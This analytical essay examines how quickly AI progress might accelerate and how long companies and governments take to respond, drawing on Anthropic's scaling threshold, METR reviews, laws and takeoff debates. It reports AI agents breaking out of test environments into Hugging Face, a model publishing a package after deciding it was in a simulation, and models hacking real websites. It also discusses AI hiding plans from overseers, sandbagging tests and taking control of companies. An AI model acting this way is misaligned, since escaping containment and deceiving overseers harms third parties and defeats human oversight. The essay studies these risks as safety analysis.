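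The evidence on useful work largely suggests that a firm wanting to replace its staff with AI models would have to wait. Even the best models fell short of an employee when Epoch tested them on its own work, and Mantell and Stewart add that open models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

Someone breaking into a computer can tolerate many failed attempts, needs no approval from a manager or regulator, and doesn't have to reorganise a company first. Epoch needed only an open model to break into Firefox. Suppose a million people can use a model that breaks into company networks, and one in 100,000 of them would do serious damage with it, making ten attackers. If adoption were ten times slower, there would still be one, which is enough for some kinds of harm. Even a model used only inside a laboratory can do harm, as one did at Hugging Face.

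Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that criminals have to adopt new technology too. The record partly supports this. Attackers in the UK used other people's tools to exploit familiar weaknesses, and ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of these attackers. Defenders found the PHP flaws first, and no mass attack followed. Eight months after Mythos Preview, nobody has reported anything close to a catastrophe from AI-assisted hacking.

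The timing fits their argument less well. Even if the rise in UK attacks did depend on the abilities of April's models, it began within months, while factories took decades to adapt to electricity. Slow adoption also hurts defenders when hospitals and small firms take years to replace old systems. Slow adoption protects people from the effects of AI only when an attacker also has to wait for others to adopt AI.

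These short intervals are limited evidence of how quickly new capabilities cause harm. Only eight months have passed since April, so the record can't yet include a harm that took a year to prepare. Even if half of all harms took three years, the ones visible now would all look fast. The figures are also biased in the other direction, because they omit any intruder who broke in over the summer and stayed hidden.

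More serious harm may well take longer. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in the UK within two years. If the first attack came at the end of those two years, it would be about two and a half years after Mythos Preview took over a small simulated company.

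## How much warning would there be, and how long do institutions take to act?

A new AI ability may appear a few months before it causes harm, but people can use that time only if somebody notices the ability and others believe them. Staff at the AI companies are usually in the best position to notice first. Governments then have to agree on a response and carry it out, which can take years. Anthropic made the best-documented attempt to notice such a change, spending much of 2026 trying to tell whether AI had dramatically sped up the company's research.

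### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, lists AI abilities that call for stronger precautions, such as automating AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold can also be met much earlier, through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

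This means that Anthropic sees, or expects to see, AI abilities improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

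In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace means fitting two years of normal growth into one, which requires 81-fold growth. Eighteenfold growth, twice the usual multiple, would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

The February version of the policy was less clear. It described AI compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic acknowledged in April that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity would be a much lower bar than doubling the rate of progress, because researchers still have to wait for experiments.

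Nobody can directly observe whether the threshold has been met, so Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have improved its models without AI, and then how much of the difference AI caused. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale and reports that the company's public statements changed quickly in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
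|---|---|
| 15 July | Last day covered by Anthropic's August risk report |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report, which puts the acceleration at less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR says Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by 15 July |
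| 9 November | Anthropic says, with some uncertainty, that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model hasn't met the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and the models it expects to build |

Zinner takes METR's "early warning threshold" to be the same one as Anthropic's. That fits the numbers, since METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures and the policy sets the threshold at two. July was a borderline case, though, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by then. METR objected partly to the wording and, Brinsa reports, suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Four days before Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had.

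Anthropic's statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because one concerns a single finished model and the other concerns where its research is heading. It makes sense to consider expectations about future models, because benchmark scores describe models whose development is already over, and a company that waited for them would always decide late. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts for future models, because Anthropic had METR remove them from the published assessment. Anthropic also hasn't said which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects from them.

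The admission of 2 November matters more than the exact date of the crossing, because Anthropic has better data about its own progress than anyone else and still did not recognise an earlier acceleration until after it happened.

Zinner found that Anthropic disclosed the crossing in a changed paragraph of its prospectus for investors, with no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and US law requires companies doing that to disclose serious risks, but a developer that stays private has no prospectus in which to do so.

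Crossing the threshold doesn't commit Anthropic to a pause. The company plans ambitious security projects, logs of all its critical AI development work, more thorough tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that an outside expert reviews. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to these goals whatever its competitors do. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to keep out the best-resourced attackers, but says it can't promise to follow those alone, because if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The problem is real, but Anthropic's position means that even a clear and timely warning would lead mostly to more monitoring.

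Mowshowitz doubts that thresholds bind companies at all. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to take precautions with an obviously risky model that hadn't technically crossed one. If he is right, thresholds are less useful to outsiders for predicting what a company will do than their written definitions suggest.

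### What outsiders can see

Most people judge AI progress by the models that companies release, but companies use stronger ones internally. In August, Anthropic disclosed one of these, called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it and wasn't slowing development broadly.

How large Model 2's improvement looks also depends on the test. It scored only 1.5 points higher than other Anthropic models on AECI, the company's general index of ability, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, the company's most capable released model at the time. Someone who saw only the general index would have missed most of the gain in the ability that matters most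 for takeoff.

According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration before it saw Anthropic's data, even though measuring AI progress is its main work. Most governments know less about AI than METR does and would probably have been surprised too.

Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies have supplied most of what the public knows about the technology and its risks. Even outside evaluators depend heavily on what a company gives them. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) assessed the model's research abilities mainly from information Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also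 had ten working days to run a few tests itself. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before publication.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. The veto right still matters, because readers can't tell how a reviewer would have written without it.

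METR's assessment of the acceleration went much deeper, but METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. Publishing ways to speed up AI research would indeed shorten the time to respond, but that is a reason to show the evidence privately to governments or auditors, rather than hide it from everyone.

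Outside reviews also take time. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report came out in May, and its review of how far research had sped up by 15 July came out on 5 November, 113 days later. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made progress in those 113 days that would previously have taken more than seven months.

A slow review can still be useful. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion for the models in question, but criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it. Half a year later, METR found that AI was speeding up research in this way.

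More access for outsiders wouldn't solve the whole problem, because companies miss things in their own systems. A letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office describes a security incident in April that the company took about three months to discover. The model involved had correctly worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Mowshowitz writes that one of Anthropic's tests had unintentionally given models internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites.

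The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much simpler failure, in which the filters stayed off for eleven months on conversations with the company's contractors. Newer models are also harder to monitor because they increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December.

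Anthropic probably discloses more than it has to, so its delays of three or four months may be shorter than those at a more secretive developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that Anthropic has also let outside evaluators work inside the company since the autumn. An evaluator who sees the data each week could notice an acceleration much sooner than one who arrives for eleven weeks and then writes a report. Whether the public or a government would hear about it sooner depends on what the evaluator is allowed to tell them.

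### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators added them during the negotiations. The law entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of these models began to apply a year later. The Commission could not inspect the models, restrict their sale or fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover until 2 August 2026.

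The whole process took five years and three months. Some of that time was deliberate, since companies need time to comply and officials need time to hire people who can inspect a model. The long process also gave legislators time to add rules for general-purpose models, which they hadn't originally planned for. A law passed in six months might have left those rules out.

US states have moved faster with narrower laws. California legislators introduced an AI safety bill in February 2024, but the governor vetoed it that September. He signed a lighter bill a year later, and it came into force in January 2026, 23 months after the first bill was introduced. The law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline starting in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

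These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. Suppose a company takes three months to discover one, as Anthropic did, and the law covers it. Officials would hear about it after roughly 105 days with a 15-day deadline, or 93 days with a 72-hour deadline. The shorter deadline would help greatly in an emergency the company had already spotted, but discovering incidents sooner would save far more time.

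Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law requiring yearly independent audits of large AI developers, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first such requirement in any US state. The audits start in 2028, at least 17 months after the governor signed the law.

Voluntary agreements can be much quicker. On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

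That would put auditors in place three months after the signing, more than a year before the Illinois audits begin. But hiring an auditor is only the start of an audit, and a company can leave a voluntary agreement when its commitments become expensive. A fair comparison with the Illinois law would need the date when a company first changes something because of a published audit, which nobody knows yet.

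### A fast emergency response

The Covid-19 vaccines are probably the best example of how fast governments, companies and scientists can act together in an emergency. Moderna gave the first volunteer a dose nine weeks after finishing its vaccine's design, and US regulators authorised it 340 days after the design was finished. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

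Much of the time saved on COVID-19 vaccines came from doing steps at the same time. Governments paid companies to build production lines and make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies normally wait for trial results, because they would lose the money if the trial failed. Researchers had also studied related viruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003, so they already knew which part of the new virus to target. It then took most of another year for half the world's people to get a first dose.

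Nearly everyone agreed on what the vaccine was for, and regulators had decades of experience testing vaccines. Neither is true of an AI that might be dangerous. People don't agree on how to test whether an AI has hidden goals, and a company could delay a decision by denying the danger. But some useful responses to AI need no factory or clinical trial. A company could stop using a model within minutes of deciding to.

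### How much AI progress fits into a response

If AI improved at twice its old pace, an 18-month response would span what used to be three years of progress. At ten times the pace, it would span fifteen years' worth. The table does the same calculation for the cases above and for two official reactions to the break-in at Hugging Face, timed from 21 July, when OpenAI accepted responsibility.

| Response | Actual time | Progress at double the old pace | Progress at ten times the old pace |
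|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report in New York, after discovery | 3 days | 6 days | 1 month |
| Incident report in California, after discovery | 15 days | 1 month | 5 months |
| White House accord, from signing to hiring auditors | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | 4 months | 8 months | 3.2 years |
| Formal EU investigation of the break-in | Over 4 months | 9 months | 3.7 years |
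| Moderna's vaccine, from design to US authorisation | 11 months | 1.9 years | 9 years |
| Illinois audits, from signing to the earliest start | 17 months | 2.8 years | 14 years |
| California's safety law, from the first bill to force | 23 months | 3.8 years | 19 years |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement | 5.3 years | 10.6 years | 53 years |

The doubled column is close to what METR thinks is happening at one company. The last column is hypothetical, and its largest figures can't be taken literally, because Forethought estimated that software on fixed chips has room for only 6 to 16 years' worth of progress. If AI improved ten times as fast, a government that took as long as the EU did would finish its law after the takeoff had ended.

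Progress could also speed up during the response, which the table does not account for. Suppose AI improves at the old pace for six months, at double that pace for the next six, and at four times the old pace for the last six. Those 18 months would contain three and a half years of progress at the old pace, two of them in the final six months. Officials who checked their plan at the halfway point would have seen only one year of that progress, less than a third of the total.

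Faster AI progress most undermines responses that depend on the details of current models, such as rules that name particular tests or amounts of computing power. A rule that requires companies to report incidents lasts much longer. It works just as well on a model three years more advanced, provided the companies can still detect the incidents.

### Would a visible accident speed governments up?

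Many people expect governments to act much faster once AI causes an obvious accident. OpenAI called its agents' break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot", so the months after July give some idea of whether that expectation is right.

The fastest reaction came from a competitor, Anthropic, which began checking records of its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, and only then found the incident from April. According to *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026), by late September both companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these aren't known to have caused any harm. The accident led people to look within days for problems they could have found earlier.

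Official reactions took months. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that weak safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

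Both reactions relied on existing laws. The Commission had gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, under a law proposed in 2021. If the accident had happened before the EU passed that law, the Commission could have asked the same questions but would have had much less power to act on the answers. Even now, some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped, and settling that dispute could take longer than the investigation.

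The White House accord came ten weeks after OpenAI accepted responsibility, which is fast for an agreement between a government and several companies. The break-in probably helped, but it's hard to say how much, because it was one of several reasons to act. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, which drew wide public attention. Dario Amodei called on 12 September for the industry to slow down. The White House also took steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

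None of this visibly slowed AI development. In October, after Anthropic's chief executive had asked for a slower pace, METR judged that the company was still improving its models about twice as fast as before. OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models in November. A company that slowed down alone would have fallen behind its competitors, and no government had required all the companies to slow down together.

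Financial regulators acted faster after the crash of 6 May 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved automatic trading halts for individual large-company shares on 10 June, 35 days later. It had advantages that AI regulators lack. It already supervised the exchanges, which knew how to halt trading, and everyone could see which prices had gone wrong. But the halts were a trial, and the more permanent system that replaced them didn't start until April 2013, almost three years after the crash.

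A worse AI accident would presumably get a stronger reaction. Nobody died at Hugging Face, and most people never noticed the incident. If AI agents shut down a country's hospitals, its government might within hours order companies to stop using them. But relying on such an accident for warning means accepting serious harm and hoping the accident happens while people can still change course. The researchers in Olson's article, who include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, doubt that there would be time. They describe a scenario in which a year's advances happen in weeks, and warn that once an intelligence explosion starts, "the window for action may close". They also say that such an explosion is far from certain.

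Accidents also draw attention to the kind of danger that caused them. After July, officials sensibly asked how companies keep agents inside their test environments, but the answers wouldn't have told them whether AI was speeding up its own development. That acceleration involved no computer break-ins and had no victims to report it, and the clearest evidence of it was in internal company data that METR saw but couldn't publish.

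## Is a slower takeoff safer?

Passing laws and investigating accidents take months or years, so a takeoff that lasted years would give people more chance to do both. Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* makes the best-known case for expecting such a takeoff.

Even a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, would be extremely fast by historical standards. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes growth of 19% a year, which the world economy has never come close to. Christiano expected weaker AI to have already transformed the world by the time the most powerful systems arrived.

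The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple model to show how sudden a slow takeoff could feel. In the model, AI can do any job a person can, people's output stays at 100, and AI's output triples every year.

| Year | AI's output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
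| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles over the first four years, and slight growth in what people produce would take it past double. It then doubles again in the fifth year, so this takeoff counts as slow. But AI's share of output rises from a tenth in year 2 to three quarters by year 5. The EU's AI Act took longer than those three years to get from proposal to enforcement.

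### Would weaker AI change the world first?

Christiano argued that somebody will build a worse version of something before a better one, because the worse version is easier to build. He also argued that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would affect the world almost as much. He wrote that most technologies have developed this way and that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception.

He thought the best counterargument was that only people build power stations, although chimpanzees have similar brains. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, while AI developers try to make every version useful. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that evolution didn't select early humans for building power stations either, so a fairly small change in a brain's design can evidently bring a very wide range of new abilities.

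Yudkowsky also argued that a technology can have 95% of the necessary parts and less than 10% of the effect. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.1% smaller than the last, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, and if each is 0.1% larger, it grows by about the same factor. Returns to software research have a similar threshold at one. But a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second, while a round of AI improvement can take months, so a self-improvement loop just past the threshold would still speed up slowly at first.

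He expected rules and bureaucracy to keep AI out of much of the economy until an AI could get around them, so output would stay on its usual trend almost to the end. This has held up fairly well so far. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and broken into hardened test networks, but the world economy is growing far more slowly than 19% a year. If AI beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028, as the AI Futures Project thinks it may, there won't be time for four years of 19% growth first.

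Christiano's predictions have held up better on AI's abilities, which have mostly risen along fairly smooth trends, apart from a possible jump at Mythos. But he also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Although he argues for gradual progress, he puts the risk of an AI takeover over the next year at about 10%.

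### What people could learn from weaker systems

Gradual progress would help mainly by letting developers recover from mistakes. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion) describes this view. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can adjust its alignment as they go. They would lose that chance only if AI suddenly leapt far beyond human ability.

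For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were far too weak to win a conflict with people, but the incident led Anthropic to start checking its own records within days. In a takeoff lasting days, the first system to escape might have been strong enough to keep people from regaining control of it.

AI of roughly human ability could also do much of the safety research, including developing ways to control its successors. People could study when it begins to hide its goals. If several companies made similar progress, none would suddenly be far ahead, and other AI systems might help contain one that went wrong.

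*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. That seems right for safety research, because someone studying how an AI hides its goals would learn more from a month with a highly capable model than from years of guessing about one. The same post warns that a ban on large training runs could let unused computing power build up. Developers could then use all of it at once when the ban ended, which might make takeoff faster.

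### Why the lessons might not carry over

Yudkowsky and Soares say on their book's website that their concerns don't depend on whether progress is fast or slow (*Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*). They explain why in another page on the site, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, where they argue that people get only one chance to align a superintelligence. They compare testing weaker AI to trying to find out whether a colleague called Bob would be a safe dictator by letting him pretend to rule a town. Bob might behave well only because the townspeople could still stop him, so the test wouldn't show what he would do with an army.

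Yudkowsky has also compared AI to a dragon being raised by a city. Whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow, people have to be right about it the first time it is strong enough to burn the city down. According to *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he was answering Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who didn't seem satisfied. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, agrees with Yudkowsky that the book's core argument works without an intelligence explosion.

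The best reason to worry about a gradual takeoff, which the dragon story leaves out, is that an AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its abilities improve gradually. Suppose an AI with goals of its own can hide 95% of a plan from the people running it. It has good reason to behave, because they would notice the other 5%. Once a slightly better model can hide the whole plan, that reason is gone and it has good reason to act. Developers could watch the weaker models behave well for years and still misjudge the better one.

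*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* rejects such a sharp division between before and after, because people's defences and experience grow along with AI. This is a persuasive reason to think the gamble is smaller when progress is gradual, since developers who have studied a series of gradually stronger systems have less to guess about the next one than those who have studied only a weak one. But they still have to guess, because no test on the weaker systems can prove that the remaining difference is harmless.

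Yudkowsky and Soares give an example from physics that also suggests how much time might be needed. Newton's laws are accurate in a huge range of situations but fail near the speed of light. One of the few early signs of this was a small error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. Astronomers knew about the error by 1859, and Einstein explained it in 1915. A two-year takeoff would give safety researchers far more time than a two-day one, but still too little for a puzzle that took 56 years to solve, unless AI did much of the research.

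### How a small lead can grow

A slower takeoff should also make it harder for one project to dominate, because its rivals have time to catch up. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project might dominate anyway. He started from Christiano's remark that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He estimated that a great power in the industrial era could have conquered the world if its technology had been 30 years ahead of everyone else's. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860.

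The value of a lead is its length multiplied by the pace of progress. At ten times the industrial pace, a three-year lead is worth 30 years of ordinary progress, and a three-month lead is worth two and a half years. At a hundred times the industrial pace, a lead of less than four months is worth 30 years.

Two and a half years is well short of 30, so by Kokotajlo's standard it wouldn't have been decisive in the industrial era. But ordinary progress in AI is much faster. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of security tasks a model can reliably finish doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow more than 80-fold in two and a half years.

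In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later wrote that his argument had mistakenly assumed a lead would stay the same length as progress sped up. Whether it does depends on where the extra speed comes from. The example in the table has a three-month lead, after which everyone's progress becomes ten times as fast.

| Source of the faster progress | Length of the lead afterwards | What it is worth at the old pace |
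|---|---|---|
| Each project's own secret discoveries | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| Discoveries that everyone shares | 9 days | 3 months |

In the first case, the projects are like two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. In the second case, the trailing project learns almost everything the leading one does and covers the same gap in a tenth of the time. Kokotajlo thought most progress would come from shared discoveries, so he concluded that his original argument was wrong. He guessed that a company responsible for about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably still get far enough ahead.

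AI companies now keep many of their best methods secret, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed, which makes the first row more plausible than it was in 2019. These secrets can leak, but Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. He noted that the Soviet Union took four more years to build a bomb despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project. His expectation looks less plausible now that AI can cheaply break into a hardened network that nobody is defending.

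Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead of the others and easily win a war, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could gain control of the government through AI-improved lobbying and activism. He usually imagines that AIs would already control the company by then.

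### Losing influence without a crisis

A slow takeoff with no single leader can also end badly. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through a long series of small changes. This would not require an AI to rebel or any one breakthrough to happen.

Governments and companies pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI does the work, that need shrinks. A government that got most of its money from taxing AI companies could ignore a general strike. A company that waited for people to approve each decision would lose business to one that let AI decide. Each step toward relying on AI might benefit whoever took it, but together the steps could leave people with no way to make governments or companies meet their demands.

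This complicates the idea that slower progress gives people more time to respond. They might have decades, but they would start responding only once they recognised the danger, and no single event would mark its beginning. By the time the loss was obvious, the people who objected might have nothing to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing it would take international coordination, regulation and a lot of new research.

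*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But people who noticed their influence shrinking could interrupt that progress, and a slow decline gives them many opportunities to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to AI isn't enough to make people permanently powerless, because they may keep the right to overrule it, the ability to replace it, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss is permanent only once they have no realistic way to regain their influence.

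A city that lets AI run its buses can take them back as long as somebody still knows how to run them, but a country whose courts, banks and army all depend on AI would find it much harder to take back control. Gradual disempowerment therefore seems possible, but the argument for it gives much stronger reasons to think people would hand over control than to think they could never recover it.

### More time for misuse and rivalry

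More time helps developers fix an AI whose goals are wrong, but an AI can be aligned and still do exactly what a terrorist asks. Sienicki and Sienicki treat misuse and careless competition as separate routes to catastrophe for this reason. If AI that can help with a catastrophic attack stayed available, and each year brought a 1% chance that somebody succeeded, the chance of at least one success would be about 2% over two years and 18% over twenty. A slower takeoff gives people time to build better defences, which could lower the yearly risk, but nobody can assume this will happen.

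A long takeoff also gives more companies and countries time to reach the frontier. If each developer has a 95% chance of being careful enough, and these chances are independent, the chance that all of them are careful enough is 86% with three developers and 60% with ten. Rival governments would have more time to negotiate, but also to steal models, cut off each other's chip supplies or go to war over who is ahead.

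It matters why a takeoff is slow. If AI is simply hard to improve, developers will keep racing and still have a reason to cut corners. If they have agreed to slow down and can check on each other, they can use the time for safety. Despite his worries about slow takeoffs, Kokotajlo now wants this kind of agreed slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox describe his group's Plan A as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development in place of the current race.

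### What forecasters expected

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, on how likely AI progress was to speed up and what would follow if it did. Eight people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

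| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Progress becomes three times as fast before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

The extreme events included a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and world energy use doubling or halving in one year. Once they imagined AI doing a month of research well, the two groups nearly agreed about acceleration but disagreed enormously about its effects.

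Both groups thought the extreme events would be much more likely if progress became three or even ten times as fast. They raised their estimates by similar factors, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. For example, if an acceleration tripled everyone's estimates, 18% would become 54% and 0.5% would become 1.5%.

Part of the disagreement was about what the question meant. The experts generally assumed that progress three times as fast implied AI as capable as people in all areas, and they expected such AI to change energy use massively. Superforecasters were split on the first point and sceptical of the second. They expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

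METR warns that such a small sample can offer only suggestive evidence. If the eight experts had been a random sample, the range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest would contain the true median about 93% of the time. That range could be very wide here, because on several questions the participants' answers differed by factors of hundreds or more. But the experts weren't a random sample, and people who choose to forecast AI may already believe it will transform the world. The gap between 18% and 0.5% is too large for a few unusual answers to explain, but it may reflect who took part as much as it reflects AI itself.

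The superforecasters have a strong general record, but that doesn't settle which group to believe. Sarma and colleagues note that too few AI predictions have resolved to show whose judgement is reliable, and that people who work together and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Both groups in the survey thought that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much, and that improvements made after the main training run were the most likely to accelerate. METR's later assessment of Anthropic partly supports these forecasts, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the doubled pace. But if AI progress across the field averaged twice the 2018–2024 rate in 2027, it would have to average four times that rate in 2028 to meet the survey's definition of a tripling.

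The survey treated AI that does a month of research better than people as a sign that acceleration might follow. It was a surprise, though, that Anthropic's pace apparently doubled while AI was still failing at open-ended research on its own. AI seems to have sped up the work by helping people who could do the parts it couldn't. This also weakens the experts' assumption that much faster progress requires AI that can match people at everything.

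None of the extreme events has happened, which is only slight evidence for the superforecasters. Even a whole forecast period without one would be only about 1.2 times as likely under their estimate of 0.5% as under the experts' estimate of 18%. If one did happen, it would be much stronger evidence for the experts, because their estimate makes it 36 times as likely.

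## What could lengthen the time to respond?

People could also decide to slow a takeoff down, and they could gain time by noticing danger sooner and preparing to act faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) includes proposals of all three kinds. In the same paper, Hinton and others warned that the window for action may close.

| What would change | Main proposals |
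|---|---|
| How soon people notice danger | Required reports on AI's share of research; auditors inside companies |
| How fast abilities grow | A speed limit; safety conditions for further development; ways to pause particular work; international agreements |
| How quickly people can act | Emergency plans; AI tools for governments; better medical defences |

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare these measures now and put them into effect as evidence arrives, because a takeoff could happen faster than ordinary lawmaking. They calculate that if AI did all AI research and returns to research stayed at recently estimated levels, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The calculation leaves out shortages of chips or data, which would slow this down.

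### Noticing danger sooner

Under these proposals, companies would have to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. With these figures, outsiders could settle questions whose answers they can now only guess. Tadepalli, for example, had to infer from Anthropic's incentives that the company had bought more computers for experiments. Chan and colleagues write that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify which figures to report.

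A company could still report misleading figures, so they also suggest placing auditors inside AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power stations. Anthropic already lets outside evaluators in, but an auditor with a legal duty to inform the government would add a lot, because the company couldn't remove the most informative evidence before officials saw it.

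Better information is probably the easiest way to gain time, though it won't tell officials exactly when to act, because nobody has precisely defined when an intelligence explosion begins. In the hypothetical attack on electricity grids, testing the model moved the first warning from day 340 to day 10. That gain of 330 days is more than any emergency plan could save, because the whole response takes only 180 days.

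### How a speed limit would work

A regulator could limit how fast AI's abilities grow, which GovAI, the research group where Chan works, calls "a speed limit on capabilities growth". Neither GovAI nor the paper suggests a number. The limit would be hard to enforce, because a company learns a model's test scores only after training it, and current tests increasingly fail to separate good models from better ones. A company could also train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests keeping some tests secret and having auditors look for signs of such training.

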